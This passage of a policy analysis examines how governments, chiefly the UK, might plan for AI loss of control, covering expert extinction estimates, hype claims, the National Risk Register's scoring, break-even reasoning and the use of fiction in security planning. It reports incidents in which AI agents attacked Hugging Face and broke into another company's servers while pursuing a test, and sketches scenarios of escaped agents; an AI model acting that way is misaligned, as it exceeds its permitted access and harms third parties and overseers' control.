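Their judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among people with strong forecasting records, the median was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Hubinger's estimate would put him towards the top of the experts' range, although his covered ten years and theirs almost eighty.

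A forecaster's track record doesn't show whether their estimates of very unlikely events are reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet by their calculation, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster from their scores. They conclude that governments should not limit people's freedom based on such estimates, because officials could not justify the numbers to the people harmed by those limits.

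The best reply is that this argument undermines low estimates as well as high ones. If no method can establish that the risk is 10%, none can establish that it is one in a million. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a forecast based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that forecast would describe today's AI, not the future systems people are worried about. Narayanan and Kapoor have given a good reason not to base a burdensome restriction on Hubinger's number, but no reason to assume that the danger is small.

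It is also hard to say which way insiders are biased. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear it are more likely to join a safety team. But some of the most worried people refuse to work for AI companies, and those who do work there have a financial reason to play down the danger. Insiders have also been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

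The number is the weakest part of what Coxon and Hubinger said. Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words in public and "express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He was in a position to hear such conversations, and Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of his assertions. This is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, though the people who feel it could still be wrong.

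Hubinger's statement that there is no plan is more useful to a government because it concerns his own field and employer, and officials can check it by asking Anthropic what its plan is. They may need more than the company's word, though. LBC notes that in the same week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

Coxon gave officials much less to check. Forlini complains that he produced no documents, described no specific occasion when a company ignored a danger, and named no project that anyone could stop. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told her that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because what he revealed was already public. Forlini still thinks the post was worthwhile, since it may encourage other researchers to speak up, perhaps with more detail.

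### Is it hype?

Many people suspected that Hubinger's post was a sales pitch. Axios describes a widespread view that it was either a terrible blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and the listing could be worth $2 trillion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The warning might appeal to investors if they reasoned that an AI system able to overpower humanity could also make a lot of money.

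An essay in the magazine Undark raised the same suspicion before these posts did. It asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that a hypothetical threat costs companies far less than dealing with the harm they already cause. Warnings of extinction could also bring companies favourable rules. If governments respond by requiring expensive licences, a company worth $2 trillion can afford one more easily than a small rival can.

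Coxon denied the charge in advance, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also seems to have given up money. Forlini, citing Axios, says that Coxon surrendered his Anthropic shares when he resigned. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. These reports seem to conflict, but they may concern different shares, since he had also worked at OpenAI. On either account, he stood to gain less from Anthropic's listing than if he had kept quiet and kept his shares, so greed is a poor explanation for his post.

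The company's motives are harder to judge. An admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence would be odd advertising. Fear also attracts politicians who want to stop the product. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence in the United States, and Sobel said he would table a bill to prohibit its development in Britain. But if investors think such bans are unlikely to pass, a company could still profit from the fear.

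A danger may be real even if a company exaggerates it. AISI has no shares to sell, and its directors reached a similar conclusion about the state of safety research. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", and that "either way, governments must now step in". But how they should step in depends on whether the danger is real. If the warnings were only hype, the remedy would be better protection for investors, not the international treaty on superintelligence that Jones proposed.

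### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say these warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

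Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

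The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

One result suggested a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The experiments therefore count against the distraction claim, at least for a single reading of five headlines, but they did not test the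 effect of years of such coverage.

In a summary from the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Members of the public don't have to choose, since a survey participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten. But a minister with one slot for a bill, or an agency with one vacancy for an AI specialist, does have to choose, and may choose badly even if voters worry about everything in the right proportion.

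Direct evidence about budgets and ministers' time is scarce. The main laws and orders of 2023, when public talk of extinction first peaked, covered both kinds of danger. President Biden's executive order on AI in October dealt with both discrimination and the most powerful models, as did the AI Act that European Union negotiators agreed in December. In Britain, Kyle excluded bias from AISI's work in 2025, but he did so in favour of security as a whole, including misuse, rather than loss of control in particular.

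Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that extreme warnings might also do damage by tempting politicians to neglect society's defences. It is easier for a government to justify restricting a few AI companies than to ask the whole of society to do the dull work of protecting itself. This is a plausible explanation of why governments neglect resilience, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how much money has moved.

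British planning for other emergencies shows that preparing for one danger can take resources away from another. In 2021 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending, examined how well the government had prepared for Covid. It found that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team had assigned more than half of its staff to a possible no-deal Brexit, and that departments had paused or postponed some of their work on pandemic flu. In this case, planning for a danger with a known date displaced work on one that might never come. If AI follows the same pattern, work on current cyberattacks is more likely to crowd out work on loss of control than the other way round.

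The auditors also found that preparing for Brexit had improved some departments' ability to handle a crisis, so work on one danger can sometimes help with another.

### Do both dangers call for the same safeguards?

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in *Asterisk* with three of their opponents from *AI 2027*, after the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let any run critical systems on its own. They also wanted developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to employ people who understand the technology.

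They shared a forecast that AI would work mostly as a tool, unable to operate by itself for long periods, until it could match the best humans at virtually everything. This now looks doubtful, because hundreds of agents spent days attacking Hugging Face. But their safeguards never depended on this forecast, and the incidents have made those safeguards look more necessary.

Protections against present harms and loss of control overlap most in cybersecurity. A company that limits what a stolen password can open is better protected against both thieves and AI agents that escape human control. There is also overlap with passive loss of control. If a lender's staff had to review its AI's decisions properly, they would be more likely to notice discrimination against applicants, and would also keep the knowledge they need to overrule the system. In these areas, a government gains little by ranking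 the two dangers, because the same measures reduce both.

Elsewhere the two priorities compete. Banks can stop voice-cloning fraud by phoning customers before making large transfers, but those calls do nothing about an agent that has escaped from a laboratory. Research into aligning AI systems more capable than people, meanwhile, won't help this year's fraud victims. The two camps in the joint essay also disagree about how much of that research to fund. Narayanan and Kapoor would put extra money into outside controls, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail once AI systems are clever enough, and so regards alignment as essential.

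Sometimes guarding against one danger makes the other worse. The July incidents happened in tests of how much a model could help a hacker, which were run with weakened safeguards. Stronger safeguards would have made the tests safer, but the testers would have learned less about misuse.

Defenders face a similar choice. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". A hospital under attack from a tool like ARTEX might want its own agent to find and repair flaws overnight without waiting for approval. The agent would need wide permissions on the hospital's most important systems, and there might be nobody awake to stop it if it went wrong.

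## How do governments decide whether an unlikely danger deserves a plan?

A government can't write an emergency plan for everything, so it needs some way to choose. The UK government keeps a classified list of the most serious dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. The register has 95 entries, ranging from heatwaves to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

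### How the register works

Each risk first needs a department responsible for it. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), this is the department that deals with the subject day to day, and it both assesses the risk and leads the planning. The health department, for example, is in charge of pandemics. This gives the work to people who know the subject, but a danger that falls between departments may end up with no one responsible for it.

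The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of the risk that planners still judge plausible enough to prepare for. In the current pandemic scenario, for example, up to half the population falls ill. Official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence calls for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario, backed by material such as intelligence reports, good data or historical precedent. A shared standard makes risks comparable, which they wouldn't be if one department described the worst flood imaginable and another described an ordinary train crash.

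Next, officials estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for deliberate attacks, because attackers can change their plans quickly. Officials use data and models for a hazard such as flooding, while for an attack they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability.

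They also score the harm the scenario would do from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine these into one impact score. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives the ranges for likelihood and for two of the measures of harm.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
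| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Finally, officials place the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it near the top corner. Panels of outside experts challenge the scores. Officials also rate their confidence in the scores and show it as lines extending from the dot on each risk's chart.

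A risk's position on the grid helps officials decide what to do first, but it doesn't determine whether the risk gets a plan. The UK government said in its 2025 resilience plan that it plans for every risk in the classified assessment. So for a danger such as loss of control, being included in the assessment matters more than the exact score.

### Chronic risks and the place of AI

The register covers "acute" risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government deals separately with "chronic" risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which erode the economy, security or people's way of life, usually over many years.

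The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Officials gathered evidence on the current state of each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped how it could trigger or worsen other risks. A chronic risk can make an acute one worse, as when a warming climate leads to more floods. Officials did not score the chronic risks, because they thought probabilities worked less well for continuous, interconnected problems.

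The AI entry on the chronic list covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, crime, cyberattacks, bioweapons and a possible arms race between countries, but not loss of control. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) also includes AI, both as a chronic risk and as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The new edition has an entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and two more for damage to data infrastructure. The guide's lists of the most significant risks and of new entries do not include loss of control.

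In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next edition of the government's main risk register would include loss of control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not answer yes or no. He replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department had a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. Officials had therefore considered the danger, but in a document outside the main system for comparing emergencies. A separate register is useful to specialists, but it does not require anyone to weigh an escaped AI agent against a flood or a power cut.

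The label matters because the government responds to chronic risks mainly by changing policy, and keeps its emergency procedures for acute ones. Changing policy suits passive loss of control. A lender whose staff slowly stop checking its AI's decisions needs better rules and habits, and an emergency committee could do little to help. But OpenAI's agents went from rebuilding their message board to breaking into another company's servers within days, faster than policy usually changes. The government seems to have noticed this mismatch. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from October, warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are used to, which sounds like an acute risk.

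### Why loss of control is hard to score

If officials did try to put loss of control on the grid, their first problem would be the lack of a record, which also makes estimates of extinction from AI so unreliable. The incidents of 2026 show that small failures of control happen, but not how often they become large ones. The method for scoring attacks wouldn't help much either, because it starts with an attacker's intent, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

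A danger can be on the register without having happened before, though. The government includes a large chemical, biological or nuclear attack, which Britain has never suffered. The lack of data is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving out loss of control than it might seem.

Disagreement among experts is a harder problem. The House of Lords Library noted in its briefing for peers that experts differ on when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk. If personal estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are spread evenly over the years they cover, Evan Hubinger's would score 4 for likelihood and the best forecasters' median estimate would score 1.

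The words used to describe likelihood can also cause confusion. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI, the UK government found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but added that many experts considered one "highly unlikely". In the register, that phrase means a chance of 5–25%, the same score as a pandemic. The experts presumably meant a much smaller chance.

The danger also changes faster than the forms do. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports AISI's finding that, since late 2024, the cyber tasks that the best models can reliably finish had become twice as long every five months, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length of those tasks would grow about 4,000 times in five years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, so a five-year estimate of loss of control is largely a guess about systems that don't exist yet.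 Officials would probably still use the five-year window, because they reserve the two-year one for malicious threats.

Officials now update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, so they can correct a score without waiting years. The government updates the list of chronic risks more slowly, and has promised a new analysis only by the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

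Another problem is deciding which worst cases are "reasonable". Officials leave out versions of a risk that they consider "highly unlikely", and the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, leaves out "extreme or implausible" ones. But experts disagree about whether a permanent loss of control is highly unlikely. Officials might settle on an agent that disrupts hospital computers for a week. That scenario would be useful, and much better than none, but ministers might then believe they had planned for the whole danger.

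The scoring also has a ceiling. A scenario that kills 2,000 people gets the same top score for deaths as one that kills everybody. This hardly matters when officials compare storms with train crashes, but it hides the main reason some experts worry about AI, which is that it might cause human extinction.

Leaving out the extremes is sensible because it keeps plans to a manageable size. Almost any danger can end in the collapse of civilisation if enough goes wrong, and nobody can work out how many hospital beds to provide for that. But this filter depends on planners' sense of what is plausible, which was badly wrong about coronaviruses before 2020.

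### The pandemic that planners expected

Britain's risk assessment put a pandemic in the highest tier of risks, but planners expected influenza and thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By January 2023, Covid-19 had killed some 211,000. That month, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a committee on risk planning, told the House of Lords (2023), "We thought we were well prepared." A senior official had told his committee that other governments regarded Britain's assessment as a "gold standard".

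So officials had picked the right kind of disaster and ranked it high, but still prepared badly. The low figure for a coronavirus was easy to defend because SARS, the best-known earlier outbreak, killed about 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and nobody in Britain. If a rule requires historical precedent, planners will tend to write scenarios that resemble the last outbreak.

In the 2025 register, the UK government explained that planners had assumed a flu plan would cover much of what other respiratory diseases required. It did cover some of it, but the plan largely assumed that the virus would spread, and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Britain therefore had no system ready for mass testing and contact tracing. South Korea, which had expanded its testing and tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, did much better at this early in the Covid pandemic.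 Britain's Covid inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

In December 2021, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, chaired by Lord Arbuthnot, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee criticised the government's whole system of risk planning as "deficient and too inflexible", according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. It also found the system too centralised and too secretive, and wanted the government to prepare for dangers that Britain had never experienced. The government agreed with "the spirit" of this in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022).

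The government has made some real changes since then. Pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, and allows for a "disease X" that nobody has yet identified. In 2025 the government also ran the largest pandemic exercise in British history. But in July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk instead of one, and it will apply the results from 2027, seven years after Covid reached Britain. If governments are as slow to correct their plans for AI, the systems that prompted the first correction will be out of use long before it is made.

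The missing scenario is easy to spot in hindsight, and the planners of 2019 could not have written one for every virus. Their avoidable mistake was to let one scenario stand for all the others. A loss-of-control plan based only on the July incidents would repeat that mistake by assuming that officials could reach a cooperative company.

### A break-even calculation

Officials can avoid part of the scoring problem by working out how likely a disaster would have to be for a plan to be worth the money, rather than estimating how likely it is. This threshold is the plan's break-even probability. The figures in the following example are invented.

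Suppose a plan for loss of control costs £50 million a year. It would cut the damage from a disaster by 5%, perhaps because people would shut down affected systems sooner, but it would not prevent the disaster. If the disaster would otherwise cost £500 billion, the plan saves £25 billion in the year it happens. The plan's yearly cost is 0.2% of that saving, so it breaks even if the disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about once in 500 years.

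Suppose the same staff and procedures would also help in a cyberattack by criminals using AI, which would cost £20 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. If they cut the damage by 5%, they would save £1 billion per attack, or an average of £20 million a year. To break even, the plan would then need to save only the other £30 million a year by reducing the harm from loss of control. The break-even probability of loss of control would fall to 0.12% a year, or about once in 830 years.

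These numbers are within the register's usual range. A yearly chance of 0.2% is about 1% over five years, which is on the border between a score of 2 and a score of 3. A minister who rejects the plan as too speculative has to believe either that the chance is lower or that the plan won't work.

A plan that prevents less of the damage is worth paying for only if the disaster is much more likely.

| Share of damage the plan prevents | Break-even yearly chance, loss of control only | Break-even yearly chance, if the plan also helps against misuse |
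|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.92% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 1.92% |

The bottom row would require a £500 billion disaster about every 50 years, which is hard to believe. Helping against misuse does little to justify a plan that doesn't work. This is encouraging in one way, because officials can learn more about how well a plan works than about how likely the disaster is. They can rehearse the plan and see what goes wrong.

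After doing the sum, someone still has to judge whether the real chance is above or below the threshold. That is easier than naming an exact figure, but people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may still give different answers. The 2% for misuse and the £500 billion are also invented, so the 0.12% result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, even though it looks like a measurement.

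The sum also treats the disaster as a purely financial cost. Britain could eventually pay £500 billion, which is not vastly more than the £376 billion that the National Audit Office estimated for the government's Covid measures, but it might never recover from a permanent loss of control. Averaging costs over 500 years makes sense only if the country survives to benefit from the years without a disaster. Households buy fire insurance even though the premium is more than the average payout, because they could not bear to lose the house. For the same reason, a government might spend more than the break-even sum to avoid a loss it could never recover from.

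A much higher estimate of the disaster's cost would make the original plan easier to justify. At £500 trillion, the plan breaks even if the chance of disaster is one in 500,000 a year. But at that figure, a plan against hostile aliens might also be worth its cost.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of this kind of reasoning in a short 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good deal.

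Huge stakes can also justify opposite policies. One official might want to stop AI development because it could end humanity, and another might want to speed it up because AI could prevent a different catastrophe. If both multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number, the choice of policy depends on whose guess is slightly larger.

The register excludes highly unlikely versions of a risk, so governments that follow it would ignore the mugger, but they may also ignore someone with a genuine warning. A less strict test is whether a measure still looks worthwhile when the most extreme outcomes are left out. The invented £50 million plan might pass, because the case for it never relied on extinction. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would be less likely to pass, since it would cost far more and its supporters rest much of their case on the extreme outcomes.

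### Choosing measures without agreed probabilities

Another approach is to look for measures that would do reasonably well in many possible futures, rather than argue about which future is most likely. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed one version, called robust decision-making, in the early 2000s. Analysts start with a proposed measure and use a computer to test it against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, then change the measure or add another to deal with those conditions. They ask only at the end whether the remaining failures are likely enough to justify the cost of avoiding them.

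Governments can start carrying out a plan before experts agree about the danger, as London's flood defences show. The Environment Agency does not know how far the sea will rise by 2100, so its plan for the Thames estuary contains several possible sequences of work instead of a single design. The agency monitors the sea level and other signs of change, and can bring forward or delay the most expensive steps, such as replacing the Thames Barrier.

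A government planning for AI might consider three futures. In the first, criminals use AI heavily but no system escapes control for long. In the second, agents escape several times a year and companies need weeks to stop them. In the third and worst, AI systems spread so widely that nobody can remove them. Fraud checks at banks would help mainly in the first future, and alignment research mainly in the third. But a team that could trace an attacking agent to the computers it runs on, and get the owner to switch them off, would help against both criminals and escaped agents. If it acted early enough, it might also prevent the worst case. Ministers could therefore agree to set up this team first, even if they disagree about how likely each future is.

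British emergency planners know they can't foresee every disaster, so they also prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. In 2026 officials reviewed 23 general capabilities for dealing with such consequences. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better off whether a storm, a ransomware gang or an AI agent has taken down its computers. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* advises organisations to write several short scenarios in which risks combine and pick the most challenging one. It then advises them to work out how that scenario might develop over 20 years or more, and to identify what they could keep doing regardless.

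This approach still depends on which futures planners choose to test. In 2019, a planner could have tested the flu plan against a thousand different flu pandemics and found it robust, without considering a pandemic caused by another kind of virus. The UK government tries to guard against such gaps by advising that workshops include a mixed group of experts and an early stage in which nobody may reject an idea as too improbable.

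A measure that does fairly well in most scenarios may still do almost nothing in the worst one. The tracing team would be of little use against software that had already copied itself to a million computers. A government that funded only broadly useful measures might never pay for the alignment research that the worst case calls for. It could set aside part of the budget for that research, but ministers would have to argue about probabilities again to decide how much.

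## Do film-like scenarios help planners or mislead them?

Planners can test a measure only against futures that somebody has thought of. Security institutions have repeatedly turned to fiction to think of more, sometimes by recruiting writers and sometimes because a president had watched a film.

### What two presidents took from films

On 4 June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager unwittingly breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) uses interviews and Reagan's papers to reconstruct what happened next. A few days later, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the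 Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

In September 1984, Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a directive on computer security. It lists foreign nations, terrorists and criminals among those who might exploit weak systems, but not teenagers. It also gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a central role in protecting computers.

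Documents from the time fit Kaplan's account but don't prove that the film caused the directive. An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), was circulating three months after Reagan's question. The CIA's cover note describes it as a revision of a 1977 policy and does not mention the film. Officials might have updated that policy without the film, although the note says including computers significantly changed its scope.

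Vessey could answer quickly because a few experts had been worried since the 1960s. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared network and steal files. Officials took little notice. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* wanted to know whether an outsider could dial into NORAD's computer, they asked Ware, who had helped to design its software. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. The film therefore brought Ware's warning to the president.

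In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145* (Reed, 1985), a federal auditor called the directive a positive step but told Congress that its scope was unclear. Many legislators didn't want a spy agency overseeing civilian computers, and a 1987 law gave responsibility for civilian standards to the National Bureau of Standards. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that official attention lapsed until about 1997, when an NSA team used equipment that anyone could buy to break into the Defense Department's networks in an exercise. Unlike the film, which had led a president to ask a question, the exercise showed officials their own systems failing.

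*WarGames* also influenced the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the anti-hacking law that Schneier thought might apply to OpenAI. Legislators watched the film while drafting the act, according to Hackcurio, a website about the history of hacking.

The law and the directive both dealt with people who break into computers, but the film is also about loss of control. The military has replaced the officers who launch its missiles with a computer, because some of them refused to fire in a drill. The computer can't tell a game from a real war, and it keeps trying to launch after the teenager wants to stop. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in 2026 when it treated real companies as part of a simulation. Officials in 1983 acted only on the threat of hacking, for which they already had experts and an agency.

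Forty years later, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a sentient, rogue AI that sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, told reporters that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI already, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023). Biden issued his executive order on AI that October, but Fortune also describes months of work on the order, including two Cabinet discussions and two meetings of his science advisers. The film may have sharpened Biden's existing concern, but the remark doesn't link the film to any particular measure in the order.

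Similarly, Matt Hancock, who was Britain's health secretary when Covid arrived, said in 2021 that the pandemic film *Contagion* had helped him foresee the rush for vaccines, though he added that it wasn't his primary source of advice. Epidemiologists had advised the film's makers, much as Ware had advised the writers of *WarGames*.

### When officials had already imagined the attack

The 9/11 Commission listed a failure of imagination among the American government's mistakes, but it also found that people had thought of using airliners as weapons before the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the commission's report, concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined".

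In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among several scenarios. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. NORAD's planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from preparing for war in Korea.

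In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a private jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's instructions on what the pilots could do, and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot crashing an airliner into the Capitol.

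More stories would have done little good, because officials weren't acting on the ones they had. The 9/11 Commission described a better method, which American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how a surprise attack might happen, identify telltale signs of it, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. Nobody had applied this method to aircraft. The commission thought that if analysts had, they would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed a suicidal pilot who could fly a large jet, and might have looked for suspicious flight students. The FBI had two relevant leads in the summer of 2001, a report from Arizona in July and an arrest connected with a Minnesota flight school in August, but neither affected the warnings.

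In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the army invited about 30 film and television people, including the directors Oliver Stone and David Fincher, to a secret evening session in California to invent terrorist plots. A second session followed a few weeks later. TheWrap's *Inside the Pentagon’s Secret Post-9/11 Summit With Hollywood A-Listers* reports that the organisers delivered the results to Wayne Downing, a senior White House counterterrorism official. One organiser doesn't think Downing asked any questions, and the other doesn't know what he did with the report. The report remains secret, so it may have been useful, but there is no public evidence that it was. The organiser who wrote it thinks that several of the ideas ended up in films.

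The US Coast Guard also asked Hollywood for help. Schneier (2006), in *Coast Guard Solicits Hollywood to Help with Movie Plot Threats*, applied his term "movie-plot threats" to the ideas that such requests produce. He objects that planning around these threats works only if officials guess the right plot. For example, an airport that trains its guards to spot one ingenious bomb gains nothing if the attacker uses a different one.

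In 2019 France's defence ministry set up a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers and artists to imagine threats several decades away, such as a nation of pirates. The writers work with military staff and scientific experts. Fayet and Ferey (2023), two French defence analysts, think that the wider movement towards games and role-play helps reveal blind spots in defence policy.

It is hard to tell whether the Red Team has done so, because much of its work is secret. The ministry says it has already made changes because of the writers' work, according to The Connexion's *French sci-fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare*. Emmanuel Chiva, who ran the agency in charge, said that all the 2021 topics were classified, partly so as not to "give ideas to our opponents" (Defense News, *French sci-fi writers set out to scare the military establishment*, 2021). A researcher writing for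 PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, found no critical debate about the project and worried about its effect on relations between the armed forces and civilians.

### Planning for zombies

In April 2011, junior American officers wrote the Department of Defense's *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)*, a plan for defending humanity against zombies. According to the archive record, they were learning the formal process that the department uses for all its contingency plans.

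USSTRATCOM's zombie plan, *CONPLAN 8888*, includes a disclaimer that it "was not actually designed as a joke". The instructors used zombies because they worried that people might mistake a training plan about Tunisia or Nigeria for a real one, with political consequences. The trainees could still practise separating facts from assumptions, assigning tasks and deciding what to do if the first plan failed. The disclaimer describes the exercise as very useful and effective, but does not compare these trainees with others who worked on an ordinary scenario.

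The same reasoning could help with tabletop exercises about AI. If an exercise imagines that a named American company has lost control of its model, and somebody leaks the script, the company's share price may fall and an ally may take offence. Officials can practise most of the same decisions with an invented company, or even with zombies, because they still have to find out who can order a shutdown and whom to call at night. But zombies would be poor practice at recognising an AI incident, which could look like normal network traffic.

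A month after the officers finished their plan, America's public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), published a post that used zombies to interest people in preparing for ordinary disasters. The CDC's annual campaign usually attracted "little more than a yawn", according to the case study *Zombies Gone Viral*, but nearly 5 million people viewed the zombie post. In *Zombie Preparedness*, the agency later called zombies "a very effective platform".

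The CDC's zombie campaign certainly got attention. But *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* reports an experiment by University of Maryland researchers in which people who received the zombie message had weaker intentions to protect themselves than people who received a conventional one. The campaign may still have done good overall, because a slightly less persuasive message can work better if vastly more people read it. Carolina Angles' *Zombie Preparedness* (2017) notes that it is hard to measure whether the campaign led people to prepare.

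### Why a detailed story seems more likely

A story can prompt a good question and still be a bad guide to probability. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

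These estimates can't both be right. Imagine 10,000 possible versions of 1983. If the chance of an invasion and a suspension is 0.47%, both happen in 47 of those versions. Relations are suspended in all 47, and perhaps in a few more where the superpowers fall out over something else. The chance of a suspension must therefore be at least 0.47%, but the first group's estimate allows for only 14 versions. In symbols:

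P(suspension) = P(invasion and suspension) + P(suspension without invasion)

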